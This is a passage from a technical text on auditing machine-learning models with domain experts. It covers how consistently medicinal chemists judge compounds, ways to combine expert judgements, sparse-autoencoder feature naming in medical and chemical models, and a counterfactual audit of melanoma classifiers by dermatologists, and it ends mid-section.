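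The most worrying result in Burton and colleagues' work came from elicitation sessions with people who knew nothing about the field. They built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. Counting the conditions in a knowledge base would not have exposed them, because wrong conditions count as much as right ones. There was also no independent standard for judging the experts' answers, because nobody knew more about the flints than the experts did.

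Many audits end with a description that someone finds convincing, such as "this feature responds to an irregular pigment network". Sounding right is weak evidence that the description is correct, even when a qualified person wrote it. An interpretability specialist with a dermatology textbook could write the same sentence, and so could a language model or a dermatologist who hadn't understood the feature.

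Two checks would help, although neither comes directly from these studies. The auditor can ask for predictions on new photographs, because predictions based on a merely plausible explanation should often be wrong. The auditor can also give the same task to people with no medical training. If their answers match the dermatologist's, those answers may still be right, but they don't show that the dermatologist used medical knowledge.

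### How much chemists agree

Even when elicitation goes well and a chemist states clearly that a molecule is a bad prospect, another chemist might say the opposite. In 2002 the drug company Pharmacia was reviewing about 22,000 compounds that it might buy, and Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram used the review to test how consistently chemists judged compounds, as they report in *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (2004). They divided the compounds into 11 lists and secretly added to each list the same 250 compounds, all of which a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected. Thirteen chemists, most of whom reviewed two lists, crossed out the compounds they found undesirable, and they were not very consistent in what they rejected. The chemists were doing their ordinary work and didn't know about the added compounds, so the result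 can't be an effect of taking part in an experiment.

Kutchukian's 19 chemists reached a consensus, defined as at least 75% of them giving the same verdict, on only 8% of the fragments. If 19 people had each accepted fragments at random at the chemists' average rate of 45%, they would have reached a consensus on about 3%. The chemists' consensus was to reject 7% of the fragments and accept 1%. Kutchukian and colleagues suggest this is because chemists remember bad experiences better than good ones. That may be so, but people choosing at random would also agree on far more rejections than acceptances, because they would each reject slightly more than half of the fragments.

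Some of the disagreement came from how the chemists understood the task. The share of fragments they accepted ranged from 7% to 97%. It averaged 13% among those who said they had picked only the best fragments and 61% among those who said they had removed only the worst. Two such chemists could rank every fragment in the same order and still appear to disagree on about half of them, which a clearer instruction would have prevented.

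Other disagreements were real. Eight of the chemists relied mainly on the arrangement of rings but didn't all prefer the same one. One strongly favoured certain molecules with three fused rings, while another rejected them. Kutchukian and colleagues don't see this as incompetence, because more than one molecule can lead to a good drug, the science is still changing, and chemists may prefer starting points that suit their own skills.

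The chemists were also inconsistent when they saw the same fragment twice. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the same chemist's two selections averaged 0.52, compared with 0.28 for selections by two different chemists. Part of the difference between two experts is therefore noise that would appear if either repeated the task.

Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried an easier task. They showed chemists at the drug company Novartis two molecules at a time and asked which they preferred, because people find it easier to choose between two things than to rate one. In two trial rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeated pairs to test their consistency. Choung and colleagues measured agreement with kappa,

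κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Agreement between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. With two options and a chance rate of about 50%, that means any two chemists agreed on roughly 70% and 66% of the pairs. Agreement of chemists with their own earlier choices averaged 0.60 and 0.59, though in the second round it ranged from 0.16 to 1.00 for individuals. Twenty pairs are too few to measure one person well.

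After the first round, chemists complained that some pairs made them choose between two obviously bad molecules. Choung and colleagues removed such pairs, but agreement was no higher in the second round, so the quality of the question may matter less than one would hope.

All three studies were about attractiveness, which is partly a matter of taste. Chemists might agree more about whether a particular group of atoms makes a molecule toxic. Security analysts also make thousands of quick judgements when they sort alerts, but none of these studies included security analysts, so applying the figures to them would be a guess.

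### Combining several judgements

Since one expert is unreliable, an auditor will usually want several. The next problem is how to turn their answers into one.

Choung and colleagues pooled their chemists in the simplest way. After the trial rounds they collected more than 5,000 further judgements, with a different pair for each one, and treated all 35 chemists as a single source. They then trained a network to give each molecule a score *s*, so that the probability of a chemist preferring molecule *i* to molecule *j* is

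P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)).

This lets them rank molecules that no chemist has compared, and the network's predictions improved as it received more judgements. But if half of the chemists always choose molecules with three fused rings and half never do, the best-fitting scores for a pair in which only one molecule has these rings are equal, and the predicted probability is 50%. The network would make the same prediction if no chemist cared about the rings.

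Once researchers have pooled the answers, other people may treat them as correct. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* describes a test that includes 1,000 of these pairs to check whether language models share chemists' preferences. If chemists agree with each other on about 70% of pairs, a model that matches 70% of the recorded answers does about as well as another chemist would. A reader who took the answers as the truth would think the model got 30% of the pairs wrong. Because only one chemist judged each of the later pairs, no one can tell from the data which ones chemists would disagree on. The same problem arises in medicine whenever developers train and test a classifier on one doctor's reading of each scan.

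In a Delphi process, each expert first answers alone, usually with reasons, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts then reconsider and answer again, often for two or three rounds. Anonymity lets a junior analyst contradict a senior one without embarrassment, and the reasons can include facts that some of the group had missed. But people may move towards the middle just because they have seen the other answers, so the coordinator should keep the first-round answers and ask anyone who changes their mind what persuaded them.

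Another approach gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Suppose three dermatologists are judging whether a feature responds to ink. On test features, one has been right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right 79% of the time, which is worse than relying on the first dermatologist alone. The ideal weight for a yes-or-no judgement is the logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That gives 2.2 to the first dermatologist and 0.4 to each of the others, so the first outvotes the other two.

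This method is limited in an audit because measuring accuracy takes many questions whose answers can be checked. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 97%. Control models can supply some answers about what a model responds to, but none about what is acceptable. For example, a biopsy can show whether a dermatologist was right about a mole, but no laboratory test can show whether ink is a fair reason for a diagnosis.

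Experts' stated confidence is not a good basis for weighting what they say. Shadbolt notes that even expert physicians can't accurately assess probabilities in their own fields, and that people tend to stick close to their first guess.

Averaging experts' ratings is reasonable when the experts are estimating the same quantity and their errors go in different directions, but it misleads when they are answering different questions. Suppose six dermatologists rate a feature from 0, a bad reason for a diagnosis, to 10, a good one. The average is 5 if all six are unsure and say 5, but it is also 5 if they disagree and three say 1 and three say 9. They might disagree because three assumed the model would be used before a doctor had examined the patient, while the others assumed it would be used after a surgeon had marked the skin. Both groups could be right, and the audit should then report that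 the feature is acceptable in one clinic and unacceptable in the other.

When experts disagree, auditors can identify the kind of disagreement by repeating some items to measure how consistently each expert answers, and by asking all the experts to state the task in their own words. If the experts still disagree, the auditors should report the separate answers and the reasons for them.

### Turning "please review this feature" into a task

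Suppose an interpretability specialist has found a feature in a melanoma classifier and sends a dermatologist the 20 photographs that activate it most, with the message "Does this look okay to you?" The dermatologist will probably see something familiar in the photographs and say yes or no. The specialist won't learn what the dermatologist saw, whether the feature responds to it, or how the dermatologist interpreted the question.

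The same request could become a session of about an hour:

1. The specialist prepares 40 photographs, 20 that strongly activate the feature and 20 that don't, with similar numbers of melanomas in each set. The dermatologist gets them shuffled, without the activations or any suggested name.
2. The dermatologist sorts them into piles, names the piles, and then sorts them again by other criteria. The specialist checks whether any of the sorts separates the two sets.
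3. If one does, the specialist takes pairs from different piles and asks for the key difference between them, as in laddering. If none does, they record that and don't press for a name.
4. The dermatologist uses the proposed description to predict which of 20 new photographs will activate the feature, knowing that half of them do. Someone guessing each photograph at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A person without medical training tries the same task with their own description.
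5. Only then does the specialist ask about validity: "Would you accept this as a reason to suspect melanoma? When would you not?" The question states where the clinic will use the model and at what point in a patient's care.
6. A week later the dermatologist answers the same questions about a few of the photographs again, and a second dermatologist does the whole task separately.

A full session takes far longer than a quick look, and nobody could run one for each of thousands of features. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on interviews and analysis for a single procedure. Full sessions make sense for the few features that change the classifier's output most, and a card sort alone may be enough to decide which of the others need one.

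## Attaching medical and chemical meanings to parts of a network

Researchers have to isolate a feature before a dermatologist can name it. Much recent work on medical and chemical models uses a sparse autoencoder for this, which produces thousands of unnamed features. Researchers have used doctors' annotations, databases, chemists' search patterns and language models to name them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

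Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained sparse autoencoders for a medical search engine, which represents every question and document as a list of numbers *x*. Their autoencoder processes the list in three steps:

*u* = W_enc(*x* − b_pre) + b_enc

*z* = TopK(*u*)

*x̂* = W_dec *z* + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_pre and b_enc are constant offsets. The encoder, in the first line, gives each of *m* possible features a score. The top-k step keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest, and any negative scores, to zero. The decoder rebuilds the list by adding up one direction for each active feature, weighted by its score. In one of their models, *x* has 1,024 numbers, *m* is 3,072 and *k* is 64, so any one text activates about 2% of the features.

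Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss,

L_rec = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

A toy version has two numbers in *x*, three features and *k* = 1. The features' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each score is the dot product of *x* with the direction. For *x* = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so the autoencoder keeps the third feature and rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with no loss. For *x* = (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so it keeps the first feature and rebuilds (3, 0). The loss is 1, and anyone who studied only the features would not see the missing part, (0, 1).

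Some autoencoders apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

The reconstruction loss includes no medical or chemical information, and a low loss doesn't show that the features mean anything. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on a medical image network and on an untrained copy with random weights. The best autoencoder for the untrained copy accounted for 91.5% of the variation in its activations, within the range of 89.0% to 94.1% for the trained network. But its features identified anatomy poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.65, compared with about 0.82 for the best features from the trained network.

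The meaning therefore has to come from somewhere else:

| Source of the names | Who supplies the domain knowledge | What experts do with the features |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels | Doctors who marked up images | Nothing, if the labels already exist |
| Known concepts | Biologists who annotated a database | Choose the concepts to look for |
| Written rules | Chemists who wrote search patterns | Interpret what the patterns miss |
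| A language model | The text the model learned from | Check a sample of names, or nothing |

### Doctors' outlines and Gleason grading

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shapes of its glands under a microscope. They assign areas of tumour to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5, where 5 is the most severe. Each pattern covers several recognizable shapes. Pattern 4, for example, includes cribriform glands, which are full of holes like a sieve.

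In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used outlines of these shapes to name features. They first trained an autoencoder that describes each square of tissue, about 32 micrometres across, with 2,048 features, about 48 of them active at a time. They then took an existing dataset of 1,015 cores (small round samples of tissue) in which three pathologists per core had outlined nine shapes.

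They trained the autoencoder further on 812 of the cores, together with a simple layer that used the features to predict what fraction of the three readers had marked each square with each shape. A penalty pushed this layer to use few features. When training ended, they named the features it still used for each shape after that shape. In total, they named 69 features after the six shapes that had enough examples.

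If one reader in three labels a square as cribriform, the target is one-third, so the method keeps disagreement that a majority vote would erase. It also relies on what pathologists draw, which avoids losing some of what experts leave out when they explain their judgments.

A separate network takes all 2,048 features as input and assigns Gleason patterns. Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features for one pattern to zero and counted how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. Because removing any features may disrupt a network, on 100 of the slides they also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each with as many features as the named set and a similar frequency of activation.

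| Pattern | Named features | Change in calls, all 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The grading network clearly depends on these features. The size of the contrast with the random sets is less certain, because those sets matched the named features in how often they were active but not necessarily in how strongly. The 69 named features supply roughly 40% of the network's input on tumour tissue, so removing them may have taken away more input than removing a random set did.

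About half of the pattern 4 calls survived, so the network must find evidence for that pattern in unnamed features. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that pattern 4 is the broadest pattern and that one of its shapes had too few examples to get features of its own. The unnamed features are also a concern for auditors because the pathologists outlined only tissue, so any feature for pen marks or a particular scanner would be among them. The network's agreement with pathologists did drop on images from one of three scanners, although Zafeiriou and colleagues think the problem arises before the autoencoder.

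The study took all its gland outlines and slide grades from existing public datasets, where pathologists had made them for other purposes. It doesn't report that any pathologist examined a feature or an ablation result. The study therefore combines medical knowledge with ablation but isn't a joint audit.

### Known concepts in DNA

Outlines work for tissue because a pathologist can see it. In a blog post on labeling features that respond to DNA sequences, Mukherjee notes that even very experienced biologists can't look at a string of the letters A, C, G and T and recognize what makes a feature respond without annotations.

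Evo 2 is a model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, trained on DNA from all domains of life. In *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes training an autoencoder on the model's 26th layer. The researchers then used contrastive feature search, which starts from a concept the model probably had to learn and looks for features that match it.

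One such concept is coding DNA, the stretches that carry instructions for building proteins. The search begins with a long piece of DNA, perhaps 100,000 letters, in which biologists have already marked the coding stretches. At every letter the autoencoder gives a list *z* of 32,768 feature values. The researcher averages these lists over the coding letters and over the rest, and subtracts:

*v* = mean(*z* on coding DNA) − mean(*z* on non-coding DNA).

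The ten or so features with the largest values in *v* become the candidates.

In an invented example, a feature for bacterial DNA averages 5.0 on coding stretches and 4.9 elsewhere, because the whole sample comes from a bacterium. A feature for coding DNA averages 2.0 on coding stretches and 0.1 elsewhere. The subtraction ranks the coding feature first, with a difference of 1.9 compared with 0.1, even though the bacterial feature has the higher average on coding DNA.

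Subtraction removes only what the two groups share. Coding DNA tends to contain more Gs and Cs, so a feature that responded only to those letters would also stand out. A fairer comparison would use coding and non-coding stretches with the same proportion of Gs and Cs, much as Rahman and colleagues had to pair their training images. Averaging also makes it harder to find a feature that responds strongly to one rare family of genes, because the feature would be zero on most coding letters.

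The researchers then checked features against the annotations using the F1 score. Precision *P* is the share of a feature's activations that fall on the concept, and recall *R* is the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature catches. The score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The domain knowledge here comes from the biologists who annotated the genomes. Goodfire describes working closely with Arc's scientists but does not say who chose the concepts or who judged the matches.

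The same search could help an auditor who has a specific suspicion. To find features that respond to ink in a melanoma classifier, the auditor would compare average feature activations on photographs with and without ink. A dermatologist would then need to review only about ten features instead of several thousand. However, the search can't find a cue that nobody has thought to label.

### Chemical rules that a computer can check

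Labels take less work to produce in chemistry. Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, and a related notation, SMARTS, describes a pattern to search for. For example, N=[N+]=[N-] matches an azide, a row of three nitrogen atoms. Once a chemist has written the pattern, software can check it against millions of molecules.

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, applied 14 such patterns to SMI-TED, a model that can turn a molecule into 768 numbers and back. For each pattern, they looked for the one feature, out of 6,144, that best predicted whether a molecule contained the group, and they did the same with single neurons. The table below shows some of their results. Its last column, calculated from the share of molecules with the group, gives the score for always answering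 "yes".

| Group | Share of molecules | Best feature, F1 | Best neuron, F1 | Always "yes", F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

A feature that was active on every molecule would score almost as high as the 0.945 for alkyl carbon. The nitrate result is more impressive, although it may rest on very few molecules. Cohen and colleagues report the best score from five rounds of testing, and a round with 2,000 molecules would include only about two nitrates.

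Cohen and colleagues also tested what the features do by setting one to zero and having SMI-TED turn the altered numbers back into a molecule. Removing the feature for a carbonyl group replaced that group with a chain of carbon atoms and left the rest of the molecule unchanged. Of the 2,501 features they tested this way, 749 produced new, valid molecules. The others produced either the original molecule or text that doesn't describe a possible molecule.

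Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, studied another model, MolFormer, on a larger scale. They started with 533 patterns from a public software library, expanded these to 2,473, and generated 2,483 more from the molecules. They named a feature after its best-matching pattern if the F1 score reached 0.5 on one set of molecules and again on a second set. The second test matters because, with so many patterns, some will match by luck. The threshold is lenient, since a feature can pass when half of its activations fall on something else.

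The features did not always follow chemists' categories. An amide contains a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen. MolFormer appears to have one feature for the carbon–oxygen pair and another for the carbon–nitrogen pair, and it reuses the carbon–oxygen feature for carboxylic acids. Someone who searched only for a feature matching the whole amide group might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent amides.

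Other features have no chemical meaning. One responds more strongly to carbon atoms the closer they are to the end of the line of text. This would baffle a chemist, because an atom's position in the text depends on where the writer started, but an interpretability specialist would expect a language model to track position.

Interpreting some features might require a pharmacologist. Cohen and colleagues describe one that selects three molecules, all of which act on opioid receptors, though only two are structurally similar. The structure they have in common also occurs in 247 other molecules, so a pattern for that structure would describe the feature poorly. But Cohen and colleagues found the feature by searching thousands for the one whose molecules shared the most biological targets, so a match on three molecules could be a coincidence. Kenneth and colleagues consider some of their interpretations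 preliminary, because chemistry has no standard list of concepts comparable to the databases for proteins and DNA.

### Language models first, doctors afterwards

For models that process ordinary text, a language model can propose names for the features. In Bouchacourt and Brison's study, a small medical language model was given the five documents and five questions that activated a feature most, plus two documents that didn't activate it, and wrote a topic, a short description and some keywords. It gave one feature the topic "bone" and a description mentioning bone tissue, regeneration and remodelling.

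A language model then read each description and estimated whether the feature would be active on new texts. Across the features of one autoencoder, the correlation between these estimates and the features' actual activity was 0.44 on the collection used for training and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. A list of words picked out by a simple counting formula did about as well, at 0.44 and between 0.24 and 0.31, though the language model's descriptions may be easier to read.

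Five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the company behind the study, then did a version of the same task. Each read a feature's description and a passage, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the feature would be active. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms.

The 30 features came from the 60 that scored highest in the automatic test, out of roughly 2,400. The result therefore shows only that doctors can use the best descriptions. Even for those, with just 30 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Averaging also hides how well any single clinician did. The descriptions were in plain language, so people without medical training might have scored just as well, but the study did not test them.

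Good feature names can explain a search engine's mistakes. One question was about the laboratory monitoring newborns need when they take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The search engine ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. It scores a passage by multiplying each feature's strength in the question by its strength in the passage, then adding the results. For the acne passage, "retinoids" contributed 0.400 × 0.375 = 0.15, while "infant health" contributed 0.400 × 0 = 0. The passage ranked high because of the words "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", and a doctor can see at once why it matters that it concerned the wrong patients.

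In another example, a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life activated a feature called "pandemic impact". The name is doubtful because the question has nothing to do with a pandemic. The feature may respond to any description of how something affects people's lives, and the examples the language model saw when naming it may have happened to be about a pandemic.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, relied entirely on a language model to name features. They studied models that read hospital discharge notes and predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. For each feature, a general-purpose language model read the ten passages that activated it most and classified it as relevant to mortality or as an artifact, such as a line break or a placeholder for a removed name. They ran this step three times, then suppressed the features classified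 as artifacts in all three runs.

The three runs agreed well, but they used the same model, so an error in interpreting a medical phrase would probably recur in every run. The label "relevant to mortality" was also very broad, since the model applied it to 71–80% of the features. One of the features that most strongly raised the predicted risk was for palliative care. This feature is related to mortality, but it partly records a doctor's judgement that the patient may be dying, so a clinic that wants a warning independent of that judgement might not accept it. Mu and Chen say that clinicians' annotations would be a stronger test of the labels.

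Blocking the artifact features improved predictions, and blocking the same number of mortality-related ones made them worse. This is evidence that the labels sort the features roughly correctly, but it can't show that any particular label is right.

Wesp and colleagues also relied on a language model. It described 100 features from each of two image networks. A separate run of the same model then picked the right description out of five for 70 features from one network and 83 from the other, where guessing would get about 20 right. The wrong options were descriptions of other features chosen at random, so the model could pick the right description even if only the body part in it was accurate. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step.

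### Measuring agreement on a name

When two experts name the same features separately, Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance. The formula is the one used for the Novartis chemists, with the chance rate *p*ₑ calculated from how often each expert uses each name:

*p*ₑ = Σ *p*_A(*c*) × *p*_B(*c*),

where *p*_A(*c*) is the share of features to which expert A gives the name *c*, and the sum runs over all the names.

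Suppose two dermatologists look at 40 features of a melanoma classifier and choose one of three names for each:

| | B: pigment network | B: ink or ruler | B: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pigment network | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| A: ink or ruler | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| A: unclear | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 14 + 8 + 5 = 27 features, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 27/40 = 0.675. Both use "pigment network" for half of the features and each of the other two names for a quarter, so *p*ₑ = 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Kappa is (0.675 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.48.

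The dermatologists agreed more often on some labels than on others, which kappa alone doesn't show. At least one dermatologist chose "ink or ruler" for 12 features, and they agreed on 8 of those. For "unclear" they agreed on only 5 of 15. An auditor who mainly cares about shortcuts should look at the table as well as kappa.

Kappa can also look alarmingly low when most features get the same name. Suppose both dermatologists call the same 36 of the 40 features medical. Of the other four, each calls a different pair artifacts and the remaining pair medical. They agree 90% of the time, but each calls 95% of the features medical, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and kappa is about −0.05. They agree on none of the artifacts, which the audit is meant to find.

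Mu and Chen's study showed a milder case of this. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement among the three runs on whether a feature was an artifact was between 0.75 and 0.81. But only about half of the features that at least one run flagged met the strict rule for suppression, which required all three runs to call the feature an artifact and unrelated to mortality.

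For ordered grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Zafeiriou and colleagues report values between 0.75 and 0.84 for pathologists who graded the same biopsies. These values are not comparable with the 0.48 above, because the weighting differs and the pathologists were grading slides rather than naming features.

Kappa also needs a fixed list of names. If one dermatologist writes "blue tint" and the other "blue-white veil", someone has to decide whether they agree, which also takes dermatological knowledge. Bouchacourt and Brison's prediction task avoids this problem because it tests what a description implies rather than its wording.

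### Why a shared name doesn't show use

A feature's name describes the inputs that activate it, so two experts can agree perfectly on the name even if the model's output does not depend on the feature. In the SMI-TED results, removing a feature often left the molecule unchanged.

A similar gap can exist for whole models. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 500,000 and 1 billion parameters. The larger models' features corresponded more closely to chemical properties, but beyond about 5 million parameters the models were hardly any better at designing molecules for a given goal.

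Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a feature, but not whether the feature's name is correct. In the Gleason study, five features are named for comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue in the middle of a tumour gland. Removing them cut the pattern 5 calls by 65%, so the network depends on those features, but how much it depends on dead tissue is unclear. Only one of the five is more closely associated with comedonecrosis than with any other shape, and the set shares most of its features with the set for cords, another pattern 5 shape that tends to appear in the same places.

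The result also depends on how the auditor removes a feature. Mu and Chen subtract the feature's direction from the original activations and leave the rest unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This preserves medical information that the autoencoder missed, but it could also leave some of the artifact behind. A small effect therefore wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the artifact.

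Testing thousands of features one at a time is slow, so Mu and Chen also estimate the effect of removal from the slope of the model's output:

*A*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ × (slope of the output along the direction of feature *j*),

added up over all the words in a note. If a feature has a strength of 2 at one word, and the output there rises by 0.1 for each unit along its direction, the feature contributes 0.2. On 30 notes, the ranking from these estimates had a correlation of 0.976 with the ranking from actual removals, although the sizes of the effects were less accurate. Mu and Chen suggest using the ranking to direct experts to the few hundred features that matter most.

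### Different autoencoders, different features

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders with different seeds can learn different features from the same activations. The reconstruction loss allows this because many sets of features can rebuild the activations about equally well. For example, one autoencoder might learn separate features for an amide's two pairs of atoms while another learns a single feature for the whole group, and neither would be wrong.

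This can change the result of an audit. With one seed, a melanoma classifier might have a single ink feature that dermatologists recognize. With another, it might have one feature for ink on pale skin and another for ink near the edge of the photograph. Removing either one alone might barely change the melanoma score, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier hardly uses ink.

Zafeiriou and colleagues tested how much the names they gave to features depended on the random seed. They repeated the naming step seven times, using separately trained autoencoders in three of the runs. For each shape, they added up the features named for it to map where it occurs, then compared the map with the pathologists' outlines. The AUC varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six shapes, but ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for comedonecrosis.

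The stable maps are encouraging, but every run trained on the same kind of outlines, which pushed each autoencoder towards the same six shapes. The individual features could still differ from run to run while their sum stayed the same. Zafeiriou and colleagues also ran the removal test with only one of these versions, so it isn't clear how much the reductions of 49% to 98% would vary between versions. Names from a language model aren't constrained by outlines and might vary more.

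An auditor can train two or three autoencoders and check whether an important finding appears in each. Features that respond to the same photographs in all of them are probably worth showing to a dermatologist. If the specialist later retrains the autoencoder, the dermatologist's names for the old features don't carry over, because feature 758 in the new one may respond to something else.

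## Medicine: judging whether a classifier uses valid signs of disease

A doctor can judge a model's reasons most easily when the model is a list of readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home with antibiotics. They tried several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the project's data contained the alarming rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

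The rule accurately described the records. Caruana (2017) explains that doctors consider asthma patients with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treat them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. The patients also tend to seek help sooner. A doctor who reads the rule knows how hospitals treat such patients, and so can see that the low death rate results from the treatment. A statistician could confirm the pattern in the data and have no reason to distrust it.

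Accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. If 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care but 20% would die if sent home, a model that predicts 5% will be accurate on any test set from the same hospitals. Using it to send those patients home would quadruple their deaths. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method, over the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read.

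Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists chest pain, heart disease and obstructed airways as conditions that, like asthma, a readable model linked to lower risk. Caruana considers the model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

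### Changing a photograph until the answer changes

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues gave dermatologists pairs of pictures to compare, because an image classifier has no rules for a doctor to read. The study later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), and DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a longer account.

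The audit covered five classifiers and one task, telling melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps, and the auditors extracted their networks from the installation files. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. Developers of other prominent classifiers declined to share their models.

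DeGrave and colleagues first tried three kinds of attribution heat map, but learned little from them except that the lesion probably mattered. A heat map can locate the important part of an image, but it can't distinguish between darker pigment, extra colours and a faint veil in the same place.

They then trained a generative model, a network that produces images, to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's output moved to a chosen value. Training minimized a sum of three penalties:

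*L* = *L*_real + 3 *L*_rec + *L*_target.

*L*_real is high when a second network can distinguish the redrawn images from real photographs. *L*_rec is high when the generator can't reconstruct the original photograph from the redrawn image, which discourages unnecessary changes. *L*_target is high when the classifier's output is far from the chosen value. The auditors started with a weight of 100 on *L*_rec and lowered it to 3, judging by eye when the changes became visible, so the size of the changes partly reflects their choice of weight.

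The generator made two versions of each photograph, one meant to get a classifier score of about 0.05 (benign) and the other about 0.95 (malignant). The auditors trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. Training each one took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor.

The pairs are useful only if the generator leaves unchanged whatever the classifier ignores. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without a red dot, then trained a generator on images in which every melanoma had one. The original method, published by other researchers, altered the dot, which would have misled an auditor. The revised version that DeGrave and colleagues used for the audit left the dot unchanged.

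### How the two dermatologists worked

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, compared redrawn versions of 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. With five classifiers, that makes 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the main reading would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

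Software shuffled the pairs and hid which classifier each came from and which picture was the "malignant" one. For each pair, the dermatologists first said which picture looked more like a melanoma. They then recorded every difference they could see and which picture showed more of it.

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list, merging similar ones such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines". For later pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or add something new. This kept the auditors' expectations out of the early answers and made the later ones easier to count.

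An attribute's score was the share of pairs in which a dermatologist noted it, averaged over the two dermatologists. The auditors called the attribute a malignant sign for a classifier if it was stronger in the "malignant" picture at least twice as often as in the "benign" one, and a benign sign if the reverse was true.

The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. DeGrave reports kappa only for agreement between each dermatologist and a classifier on which picture looked more malignant, not for agreement between the dermatologists. These values were generally positive, but ModelDerm had negative values on dermoscopic images, meaning its choices matched the dermatologists' less often than chance would predict.

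The scores are therefore a poor measure of importance, since a cue noted in 40% of pairs may just be easier to see than one noted in 20%. The selection of images also limits the result, because lesions that are hard to redraw may well be missing. A photograph was included only if, for all five classifiers, the redrawn versions fell on the correct sides of the decision threshold and neither dermatologist saw serious artifacts. The 92 ordinary photographs came from a collection of 889.

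### Which cues were valid

DeGrave and colleagues compared the cues with the dermatological literature and the opinions of the two dermatologists. These are the main ones:

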